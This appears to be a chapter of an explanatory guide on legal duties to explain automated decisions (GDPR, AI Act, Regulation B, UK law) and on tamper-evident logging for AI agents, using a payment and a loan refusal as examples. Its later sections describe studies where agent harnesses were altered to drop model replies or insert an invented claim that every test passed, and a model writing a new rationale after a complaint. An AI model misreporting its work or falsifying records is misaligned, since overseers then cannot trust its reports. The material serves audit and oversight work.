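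The rationale also records the grounds the approver gave the company at the time, which matters to anyone who relied on them and wherever the law requires reasons. Here the approver gave two grounds, but the policy has at least three criteria. The omission proves that the payment went out without any finding on the phone call, and the harness could have detected this at 14:03:01, before it sent the money. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the third criterion, because the log doesn't directly show the model's reasoning.

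## Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions

The company in the payment case could decide for itself which reasons its approver had to give, because no law entitled anyone outside it to an explanation of that approval. A bank that refuses a loan has less freedom. Suppose a bank's AI approver turns down Anna Berger's application for a €6,000 personal loan. She would have some right to learn why in the EU, the US and the UK, but each defines an adequate answer differently, so the bank would need a different record in each.

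### Data protection law in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

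In lending it's often unclear who makes the decision, because a credit agency calculates a score and a bank acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German dispute over the credit agency SCHUFA, that the agency's score can itself be the automated decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, the test is whether the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

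A bank therefore can't assume that Article 22 no longer applies once a clerk reviews the model's verdict. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so extending it to a clerk inside the bank is an inference, though a natural one. If the clerk confirms nearly every verdict within seconds, the model's verdict looks like the real decision. To show otherwise, the bank would have to log which documents the clerk opened, how long the review took and how often clerks overruled the model.

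In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled much of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its score, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate, and CK went back to court to enforce that finding.

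The expert appointed by the enforcing court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the data, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the calculation.

The CJEU set a different standard, holding that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her personal data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complex processing doesn't excuse a company from giving an explanation. The court reasoned that people can't contest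 a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

The CJEU also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it had reported to CK and the one that led to the refusal. Even a clear explanation would therefore fail if it described a procedure that the company didn't use. Berger's bank would need the approver's full input and the policy in force to show that its explanation matches the refusal. Article 15 also lets her check whether the personal data were correct, and the bank couldn't show her the data if it had kept only a hash of its copy.

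### Explaining a refusal by its alternatives

For profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested that a company might satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by explaining how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is useful for a bank with a language model, which has no readable formula to summarise. The bank can change one fact in Berger's stored file and rerun the approval. Suppose it gets these invented results:

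| Monthly income in the file | Approvals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| €1,900 (her real income) | 11 |
| €2,200 | 46 |
| €2,500 | 91 |

The bank could then write that the approver would very probably have granted the loan if she had earned €2,500 a month. It couldn't honestly say this was certain, because 9 of the 100 reruns at that income still ended in refusal. A language model gives a probability instead of the definite threshold a scoring formula gives, and the court's suggestion doesn't cover how to present that probability.

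The answer also depends on which fact the bank varies. Repaying an old loan might have raised the applicant's chances as much as a higher income, and a bank that tests only income would not find that out. The bank should decide in advance which facts to test, and test them all. It should run the tests when it refuses the loan, because an access request may arrive after the provider has retired the model.

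### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK any more. Austrian law supported this argument by generally excluding access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a rule that fixes the outcome in advance, because the competing rights have to be weighed in each case.

A company that believes its explanation of an automated decision would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may receive. The authority or court can allow partial disclosure, but protecting secrets shouldn't lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

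In Berger's case, the bank might regard its prompt and lending policy as secret. It could send her a short explanation and give the authority the full prompt, the policy and the stored input, so the authority could check the explanation against them. But the bank can't hand over material it doesn't have, such as hidden text that the model's provider added to the prompt, and the judgment doesn't address that situation.

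### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

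Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so Berger's refusal would fall within Article 86. However, the annex exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so someone whose payment such a system blocks would not have this right under the credit heading.

Article 86 applies even when a decision isn't solely automated, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. It is therefore mainly useful for decisions that a clerk makes with help from an AI system. The record has to describe how they divided the work, including the output the clerk received, whether the clerk could depart from it and what the clerk added.

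Article 86's start date depends on a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 postponed until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives that date for all provisions the amendment didn't delay, though it doesn't discuss Article 86.

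A deployer could reasonably argue that no system is "high-risk" under Article 86 yet, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. The reasons given in the amendment, which EUR-Lex publishes, count against this argument. The amendment attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities, but a bank needs no technical standard to explain a refusal. Until a court settles the point, it is safer for a deployer to treat the right as already in force.

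### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for an *adverse action*, such as a refusal of credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender can include the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must include the principal grounds, and answers such as "internal policy" or "you failed to achieve a qualifying score" are insufficient under Regulation B.

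The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to find the principal reasons in a points-based scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. With invented figures:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 28 | 18 |
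| Existing debt | 22 | 37 | 15 |
| Payment history | 40 | 42 | 2 |

The lender would name time in the current job and existing debt. The other method uses the average of all applicants, so it could produce a different list of reasons. A lender that uses a scoring system has to name the actual reason, even if its connection to creditworthiness seems odd, but doesn't have to explain why the factor counted against the applicant.

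A language model that reads a loan file doesn't give each factor points that the lender could compare. Regulation B classes every system that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental". Under the commentary, the reasons for a judgmental decision must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but when a model decides alone, there is no such person. The lender can prove that a factor was in the model's input, but this doesn't make it a principal reason. Changing one fact at a time and rerunning the approval would come closer to identifying the principal reasons, although the commentary was not written with such tests in mind.

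In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes and enforces Regulation B, said that a lender can't excuse missing or vague reasons by saying its model is too opaque to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that lenders can't simply tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm refuses applicants because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't specific enough.

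Under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the standing of both circulars before citing them. Circulars state an agency's view of the law and don't bind lenders by themselves. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal either, but it makes the bureau less likely to enforce the duty as the circulars described.

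### The UK's rules since 2026

Britain kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, allow organisations to automate significant decisions on most lawful grounds but keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must then give the person information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. "Information about the decision" is looser than "reasons". The right of access still covers the logic of automated decisions, but UK courts don't have to follow the CJEU's 2025 judgment, although they may take it into account.

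| Law | What the organisation must explain to Berger | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles it actually applied, and which of her data it used | Full input, policy, model version, and reruns with changed facts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The verdict as the clerk received it, and what the clerk did with it |
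| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | The factors that counted against her, and the method that ranked them |
| UK rules | Information about the decision, and how to contest it | The verdict, its grounds, and any human review with its result |

### Reasons held at the time

Courts that review public bodies have long asked whether an authority may defend a decision with reasons it didn't give when it decided. In the US the leading case is *SEC v Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates securities markets, had barred the managers of a utility company from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. It based the order on earlier court decisions about the duties of company managers, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support it. The Commission's lawyers also argued that the agency's own expertise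 justified the order. The court refused to uphold the order on a ground that the agency hadn't relied on when issuing it.

The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result but this time based it on its own expertise. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. An agency can therefore replace a bad reason by making a new decision, but its lawyers can't supply a better reason for the old one.

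The English Court of Appeal reached a similar position in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996). Mr Ermakov had moved his family from Greece to London and applied for housing as a homeless person. The council refused, writing that it wasn't satisfied that relatives had harassed the family in Greece. After he went to court, the council's officer gave a different reason, that the family could reasonably have stayed in their Greek home even if relatives had harassed them. The court rejected the new reason and quashed the decision. It held that later evidence could clarify the original reasons or, in exceptional cases, correct them, for instance where a typist had left out words.

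In a 2001 case involving Chelsea College of Art, the High Court listed questions that help a judge decide whether new reasons clarify the original ones or replace them. The judge should ask whether the new reasons are consistent with the old ones, whether they were really the original reasons, how much later they were given, and whether there is a real risk that someone composed them to support the decision.

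### A rationale generated after a complaint

Both *Chenery* and *Ermakov* can be applied to automated decisions, though neither case involved a machine. Suppose a council uses an AI system to decide applications for emergency housing, and it refuses a family with the recorded reason "Applicants left their previous home voluntarily". The family objects that their landlord evicted them. A council officer sends the file back to the model and asks it to explain the refusal, and the model returns three detailed paragraphs about the family's savings.

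The new text fails on all of the High Court's questions. It gives a different ground, it appeared only after the complaint, and the model generated it to explain an earlier refusal. Nobody can show that it was the original reason, because the model has no memory of the first decision. Westminster's officer could claim to remember what he had thought, and the court still rejected his evidence.

A new text that agreed with the old rationale would be little better as evidence. If the model wrote that the family had "left voluntarily, as their own statement confirms", the council might offer this as clarification, but the agreement would prove little because the officer gave the model the file and the outcome and asked it to connect them.

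The council would be in a stronger position if its letter had shortened or misquoted a longer rationale that the harness stored at the time. It could then produce the stored text as the kind of correction that *Ermakov* allows, provided it could prove that nobody wrote or edited that text after the complaint.

Reruns could be relevant to whether a court grants a remedy, because English courts must normally refuse one if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the authority's error. The council might report that 97 of 100 reruns also produced a refusal, but those reruns would repeat the error if the input still stated that the family had left voluntarily. The council would have to correct the file before the reruns, and the results would then be evidence about the likely outcome, not about the council's original reasons.

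The council can also decide again, as the Commission did after *Chenery*. It should then create a new approval record with the new date, the corrected file and its own reasons, and leave the old record unchanged.

Neither case binds Berger's bank, because it is a private company. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, and the commentary on Regulation B requires the factors the lender actually considered. A rationale that the model wrote after her complaint might describe neither, so the bank still shouldn't send it to her.

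### Lawful reasons and true causes

A bank can satisfy these rules without knowing what caused its model's verdict. Suppose it tells Berger that her income was too low. A regulator would probably accept that explanation if her income was below the policy's threshold and changing it in reruns changed the verdict. The original verdict might still have depended on something else in the file, such as the age of her bank statement. Regulation B would require the bank to name that factor if it was a principal reason. But the previous section's experiments with swapped dates suggest that the approver's own text might never mention it, so neither Berger nor the bank would have reason to suspect a breach.

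Courts that review public bodies usually test the reason an authority gave, without investigating whether it had an undisclosed motive. In 2019, however, the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived. That evidence included internal correspondence showing how the government had arrived at its explanation. A single model call leaves no comparable correspondence against which to check its rationale.

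The bank can make the lawful reason match the cause more closely if the model only extracts facts and an ordinary program decides, as in the findings format for payments. Then "income below €2,200" is both the reason in the letter and the cause of the refusal. The model could still have misread Berger's income, but she can check that figure herself.

### When the wrong decision is an approval

Most of these duties protect people who have been refused something. Regulation B requires reasons for adverse actions, so a lender that grants a loan it should have refused owes the borrower no explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only if the person considers the decision harmful to them. Article 22 of the GDPR isn't limited to refusals, but people who got what they asked for rarely have a reason to use it.

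Nobody could have used these laws to demand reasons for the €48,000 payment. The supplier, Harlow Castings, is a company, and the GDPR protects only natural persons. Harlow Castings also hadn't applied for credit or a public benefit, and the approver hadn't decided against it. The approval harmed the company because the money went elsewhere. Harlow Castings can still sue for its unpaid invoice, but that claim depends on whether it received the money, not on the approver's reasons.

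Identity theft is a likely exception. If a fraudster applies for a loan in Berger's name and an AI approver grants it, she is left with a debt she never asked for. She has a strong argument for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), because the lender has processed her personal data and the decision affects her legally or in a similarly significant way. She would want to know which data the lender used to identify her and what it did to check them. The lender can answer only if it keeps the full input for approvals as well as refusals.

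## How tamper-evident storage works

The council in the housing example could rely on a stored rationale only if it could prove that nobody had edited the text after the complaint. An ordinary database can't provide that proof, because an administrator can change "Phone call to supplier: None" to "13:40, confirmed" in the record of the €48,000 payment, and the changed row looks like any other. Tamper-evident storage lets somebody else detect the change later, though it doesn't stop the administrator from making it.

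### A chain of five payments

The simplest method is a *hash chain*, in which each entry stores a hash that depends on all the entries before it. If rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", the link stored in entry i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

with h₀ set to zero. To check entry i, a reader applies the formula to the stored record and the previous stored link, then compares the result with the stored hᵢ.

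Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the table uses a toy version. To get each link, it multiplies the previous link by 7, adds the payment in euros, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. An employee later changes the third payment from €48,000 to €4,800.

| Entry | Payment | Original link | Link recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,200 | 203 | 203 |
| 2 | €310 | 734 | 734 |
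| 3 | €48,000, later €4,800 | 297 | 965 |
| 4 | €75 | 160 | 848 |
| 5 | €960 | 86 | 914 |

If the employee changes only the amount, the check on entry 3 fails because the formula now gives 965 but the entry still holds 297. Entries 4 and 5 pass because their checks start from unchanged stored links. If the employee also replaces 297 with 965, entry 3 passes and entry 4 fails. Replacing a link moves the failure to the next entry, until the employee has replaced all three links and all five checks pass.

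In the toy version, adding €997 to a payment leaves its link unchanged, a flaw that real hash functions don't share. With SHA-256, a common hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

A chain is weakest at its end, because deleting the latest entries leaves the rest valid. If the employee deletes entries 3 to 5, entries 1 and 2 still pass the checks. In a short test of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, the checks caught every changed entry and forged signature but missed the deletion of the latest entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

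Conversations with a model are harder to chain because they can branch. *VCT* (2026) treats each request and its response as one entry, so replacing the response breaks the link. But it notes that an ordinary chain can't represent a conversation that legitimately continues in two directions. A company that chains whole agent sessions would have the same problem whenever a user returns to an earlier message and tries something else.

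### A checkpoint outside the company's reach

The original chain ended in 86 and the rewritten one ends in 914, so anyone who had noted the 86 could detect the fraud. A *checkpoint* is a signed record of the last link, the number of entries and the time. Readers can also use the number of entries to detect deletions from the end of the log.

The checkpoint must be stored somewhere the employee can't change it. If the company keeps its only copy in the same database, the employee can rewrite that too. The company could instead send each checkpoint to its external auditor.

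Suppose the payment gateway writes approval record 8841 at 14:03 and sends the auditor a checkpoint at 14:05. Two weeks later, an investigator recomputes the chain and gets the same value the auditor received. The match proves that no record up to that checkpoint has been changed, reordered, added or removed since 14:05.

The check shows that the record hasn't changed since the checkpoint, which was made two minutes after the record was written. The usual summary, "the record is unchanged since it was written", is accurate only if nobody changed the record during those two minutes. Someone who controlled the gateway in that time could have replaced "None" with an invented phone call. More frequent checkpoints shorten the gap, but they don't show that the gateway's entries are true or that it logged every payment. The next section covers those problems.

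### Merkle trees

To prove that one payment belongs to a chain, the company has to supply a hash for every later entry as well. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. For eight records it looks like this:

```
                      root
              /                  \
          n1234                  n5678
         /     \                /     \
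      n12       n34          n56       n78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    n1   n2   n3   n4      n5   n6   n7   n8
```

1. The company hashes each record, so that n3 = H(0 ‖ record 3).
2. It hashes each pair of neighbours, so that n34 = H(1 ‖ n3 ‖ n4).
3. It repeats the pairing one level up, so that n1234 = H(1 ‖ n12 ‖ n34).
4. It pairs the last two hashes to get the root, which goes into the checkpoint.

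The leading 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record and three hashes: n4, n12 and n5678. The auditor hashes the record to get n3 and combines it with n4 to get n34. Combining n34 with n12 gives n1234, and combining that with n5678 gives the root. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, record 3 was in the log when the company made that checkpoint. The auditor can check this *inclusion proof* without reading the other seven records.

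A *consistency proof* shows that the log only grew between two checkpoints. Suppose the auditor holds an old checkpoint over six records, with root H(1 ‖ n1234 ‖ n56), and a new one over all eight. The company supplies n1234, n56 and n78. The auditor combines n1234 with n56 and compares the result with the old root. Then the auditor combines n56 with n78 to get n5678, combines n1234 with that, and compares the result with the new root. Both calculations use the same n1234 and n56, so the first six records can't have changed. If the company had altered record 3 in between, no single value of n1234 would match both roots.

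Doubling the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. A log of a million records needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A consistency proof for that log needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. In a hash chain of the same length, proving that a randomly chosen record belongs takes about 500,000 later hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

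*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) makes the same comparison for 80 million events. A chain would need an 800-megabyte trace, whereas the paper's tree gave a 3-kilobyte proof. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core and spent 83% of that time on signatures. With the signing done elsewhere, it could have added 10,500 per second. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes alongside 14 gigabytes of log text. The prototype produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events, but only 32 per second for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch them from disk. Even the slowest of these speeds would be enough for a company with a thousand payment approvals a day.

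Crosby and Wallach point out that tamper-evident storage works only if somebody checks it, because a keeper who knows that nobody will audit an entry can change it without being caught. They assume that the keeper may be dishonest from the first day and that at least one auditor is honest. Whoever submits an entry should pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, so that the submitter can't later help the keeper rewrite the entry.

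### Who holds the signing key

The signature on a checkpoint proves only that someone with the private key signed it. If the key sits on the same machine as the log, an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite the chain and sign the new version. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system for sealing records of agent runs and acknowledges that a key holder can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

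| Key holder | Who could sign a false log |
|---|---|
| The agent | The agent, or anyone whose planted instructions it follows |
| The harness | Anyone who controls the machine it runs on |
| A separate recording service | That service's administrators |
| An outside party | The outside party, which may also sign false entries that the company sends it |

An agent that can run shell commands may also be able to read a signing key stored in a file. Keeping the key in a hardware device that signs without releasing it prevents copying, but an intruder can still send the device data to sign for as long as the break-in lasts.

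In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that an agent's own records are useful for monitoring but can't settle a dispute with a third party. They want a separate auditing service to sign the records with its own key, and each outside service to record the agent's request as it arrived. In the payment case, the gateway's entry would then contain the account number it received, even if the harness had logged a different one.

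Amazon's CloudTrail logs calls to the company's cloud services. Amazon delivers signed digest files with the log, so a customer can show that its own staff haven't altered the records. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that this doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon itself, which signs the files. The signed files also cover only the calls, not what an agent's model received and returned.

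### Keys that change with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a way to protect old entries on a machine that an intruder may later take over. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the details. The machine starts with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry j, it uses the key Aⱼ to compute a *message authentication code* over the chain's latest link. This code is a kind of hash that only someone with the key can produce. The machine then replaces the key with

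Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

and erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key A₅₀₁. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to get A₅₀₀, so the intruder can't forge a replacement for any earlier entry. The trusted computer can compute every key from the first key, A₀, and check each entry's code.

The intruder can still write anything from entry 501 onwards and can delete old entries, although the trusted computer would notice the deletions at the next contact. Schneier and Kelsey add that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to the trusted computer doesn't need the scheme, because it can send every entry there immediately.

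For a company's own records, the most important limit is that the machine must erase its old keys. A company that secretly kept the first key, A₀, could rewrite the whole log with valid codes. The scheme therefore protects a company against intruders, but the company's suppliers still have to trust it not to alter the log.

The same paper describes an extra precaution that takes little effort, in which two machines can regularly write each other's latest link into their own logs. If the harness and the payment gateway did this every hour, anyone rewriting one log would also have to rewrite the other.

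### Timestamps from outside

In the example from the section on record fields, the matching hashes didn't show whether someone had written the approval that evening to cover a payment already made. A trusted timestamp can rule this out. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the gateway sends only the record's hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement with the hash and the current time.

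The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, but the record could be much older. If approval 8841 has a timestamp of 14:03, nobody wrote it that evening. To prove that the approval came before the payment, the gateway would have to wait for the timestamp before sending the money. That is stronger evidence than the self-reported timing field in Sharif's draft.

An authority could also backdate a statement. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta addressed this in 1991 by introducing hash chains for timestamps. Each timestamp includes a hash of the one before, so the authority can't add a backdated one without changing later timestamps that other customers already hold. Surety, the company they founded, also printed a hash each week in the *New York Times*, so it couldn't rewrite its history without altering copies of the newspaper in libraries and homes.

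### Write-once storage

Hashes and signatures can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Schneier and Kelsey note that prevention requires a medium nobody can overwrite, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. They mention that Clifford Stoll, who tracked an intruder through research computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose. Cloud providers now sell a software version, which prevents files from being changed or deleted before a set date.

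Crosby and Wallach object that write-only appliances work only as well as their makers built them. A company can also get around write-once storage by burning a second disc with a different history and throwing away the first. An auditor with a checkpoint can tell whether a disc is genuine.

A checkpoint isn't a substitute for storage, either, because nobody can recover lost records from a hash.

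### Two histories for two readers

A dishonest keeper can also maintain two logs. Suppose the company's insurer covers fraud losses only if the company followed its own policy. The company gives the insurer a log that records a phone call to the supplier at 13:40, and gives its auditor one with "None" in that field. Both logs have valid links, signatures and proofs, and every new checkpoint extends the one before it. Neither the insurer nor the auditor can detect this *split view*, or *fork*, alone, but they would discover it as soon as they compared checkpoints for the same number of entries.

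Certificate Transparency, the best-known public log system, also faces the risk of a split view, in which a log shows different versions to different readers. A certificate lets a web browser confirm that a site using a bank's name belongs to that bank. The system records certificates in public Merkle trees, so a bank can look for certificates it never requested. Its designers identified the split-view risk but left detection to a separate process called *gossip*, in which readers exchange checkpoints.

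Another defence is a *witness*, an independent party that stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log. It signs a new checkpoint only after checking a consistency proof between the old checkpoint and the new one. A reader accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's design, witnesses sign every checkpoint in this way.

The number of required signatures determines how many witnesses a company would have to corrupt to show different readers conflicting histories. If there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, who would have to sign both histories. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three witnesses must cheat. With three required signatures, one is enough. With two, the company doesn't need to corrupt any, because it can show each history to a different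 pair of honest witnesses.

A company can keep its tamper-evident log private. A checkpoint contains a count, a hash, a time and signatures, so the company can give it to a bank or an auditor without disclosing any payments.

### Systems built for AI agents

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI agents' actions. They mostly combine existing techniques and, like Aegis, add only a small delay to each action.

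| System | Time per action | Alterations detected in tests | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds, against 20 for plain logging | Edits, deletions, reordering and forks | Entries written after an intruder takes over |
| PunkGo, Zhang | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | An edit to one of five entries | Someone with full control of the machine can rebuild the tree |
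| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | 174 microseconds, for all security checks on a request | Changed entries and forged signatures | Deletions from the end of the log |

Each system's developers measured it themselves on a single computer, so the figures give little indication of performance under heavy load. Signing and verification also mean different things in each system, so the times are only roughly comparable.

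The Agent Flight Recorder experiment shows what each layer adds. The researchers generated a log of 10,000 artificial agent actions and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. Plain logging detected nothing. A hash chain detected edits and deletions at every position except the final entry, which had no successor to store its hash. Adding a Merkle tree over every 100 entries made tampering with the final entry detectable too. The researchers did not alter the stored tree, so the test doesn't show what happens when an intruder also recomputes the tree.

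Bindschaedler and colleagues detected none of the ten forks with the chain or the tree, and detected all ten only after they also published each group's root on a public blockchain.

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, which the paper's summary describes as the amount added. Plain logging accounts for 20 microseconds and 272 bytes of that total, so the protection itself adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds, because the system prepared and signed a blockchain transaction after every 100 entries.

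### What a blockchain adds over a witness

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single one can easily rewrite it. Agent Flight Recorder posts only checkpoints to a blockchain, and the records themselves stay with the company. The researchers measured the computing fees for 100 postings on a test network and estimated the price from assumed exchange rates. Posting a checkpoint for every 100 actions would cost about $6,900 per 100,000 actions on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

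Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand whose signature to trust. They accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They also say that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already have an agreed auditor, but the paper tests neither.

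The advantage is also limited. Each company has to announce in advance which blockchain account posts its checkpoints. Otherwise it could post two histories from two accounts and later produce whichever suited it. The other side therefore needs to know which account to check before a dispute starts, much as it would need to know the name of a witness. It also needs the company to hand over the records, because the blockchain has only their hashes.

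The remaining advantages of a public blockchain over a witness are that it is much harder to influence and anyone can read it years later. A witness can go out of business, lose its copies or come under pressure from the company. The difference could matter when agents from two companies with no contract do business with each other. Zhang decided against a blockchain for a personal computer because the goal there is to protect one user's history from that user's agents, and no rival organisations have to agree on anything.

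Harlow Castings and its customer have a contract, so they could name a witness in it. If the customer sent that witness a 200-byte checkpoint every minute, it would send about 105 megabytes a year. At the prices in the Agent Flight Recorder paper, posting the same checkpoints would cost roughly $1,200 a year on the cheaper network and $3.6 million on the main one.

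## Detecting missing and false entries

Even a checkpoint held by a witness covers only the entries that reached the log, so it can't expose a payment that the harness never recorded or an entry that is false. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's design goals.

### Why one program writes everything

The harness is the natural place to write the log because no other program handles every step between the model's request and the result the model receives. But the harness may never run a requested command, or may return only part of the output. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that the agent's transcript alone may not reveal either problem.

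Signing the entries doesn't change who writes them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for every tool call with a key the model can't read. The model can't pass off an invented call as real because it has no receipt for it, but the harness could sign a receipt for any call, real or invented. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes much more detailed records of what passes through an agent system, but the harness also writes the hash-chained log that holds them.

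### False records that pass the check

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited the source code of sixteen frameworks for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a log that an outsider could check against something the harness hadn't written, and found none. Three frameworks had a partial substitute, an append-only audit log whose contents the reader has to take on trust. The other thirteen had neither. Fourteen either kept no durable session record or kept one that they rewrote or deleted in normal operation. Language models did the scoring and had to cite a real file and line for each score. A second vendor's model repeated the audit and also found no such log. The audit excluded Claude Code because its source isn't public.

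The researchers then modified one of these harnesses, aider, to write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In the other 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain over aider's record verified in all 28 runs, because it covered whatever aider had written.

Harnesses also omit entries without any interference. In 28 unmodified runs of SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the saved record. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent rejects, and in 14 it had added an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. SWE-agent reported these rejections to the model but saved neither the calls nor the rejections. If an approver's harness did the same, an investigator would find no sign that an agent had tried something and been stopped.

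### What readers notice

To test whether a careful reader can spot a false record, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks. They copied 115 of the resulting records and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. Three models and a panel of people judged the altered and unaltered versions without seeing the two side by side.

The models also had to explain what had gone wrong in each run, cite passages as evidence, and state whether each passage was corroborated or only the agent's own account. The researchers checked these labels with a fixed rule that counts a test's output as corroboration, for example, but not the agent's sentence "All checks pass".

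| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered copies flagged | Citations the reader called corroborated | Citations corroborated under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

Gemini caught 85% of the altered copies but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Claude flagged only 5% of the unaltered copies, but if one record in a hundred were false, only about one in twelve of its warnings would be right.

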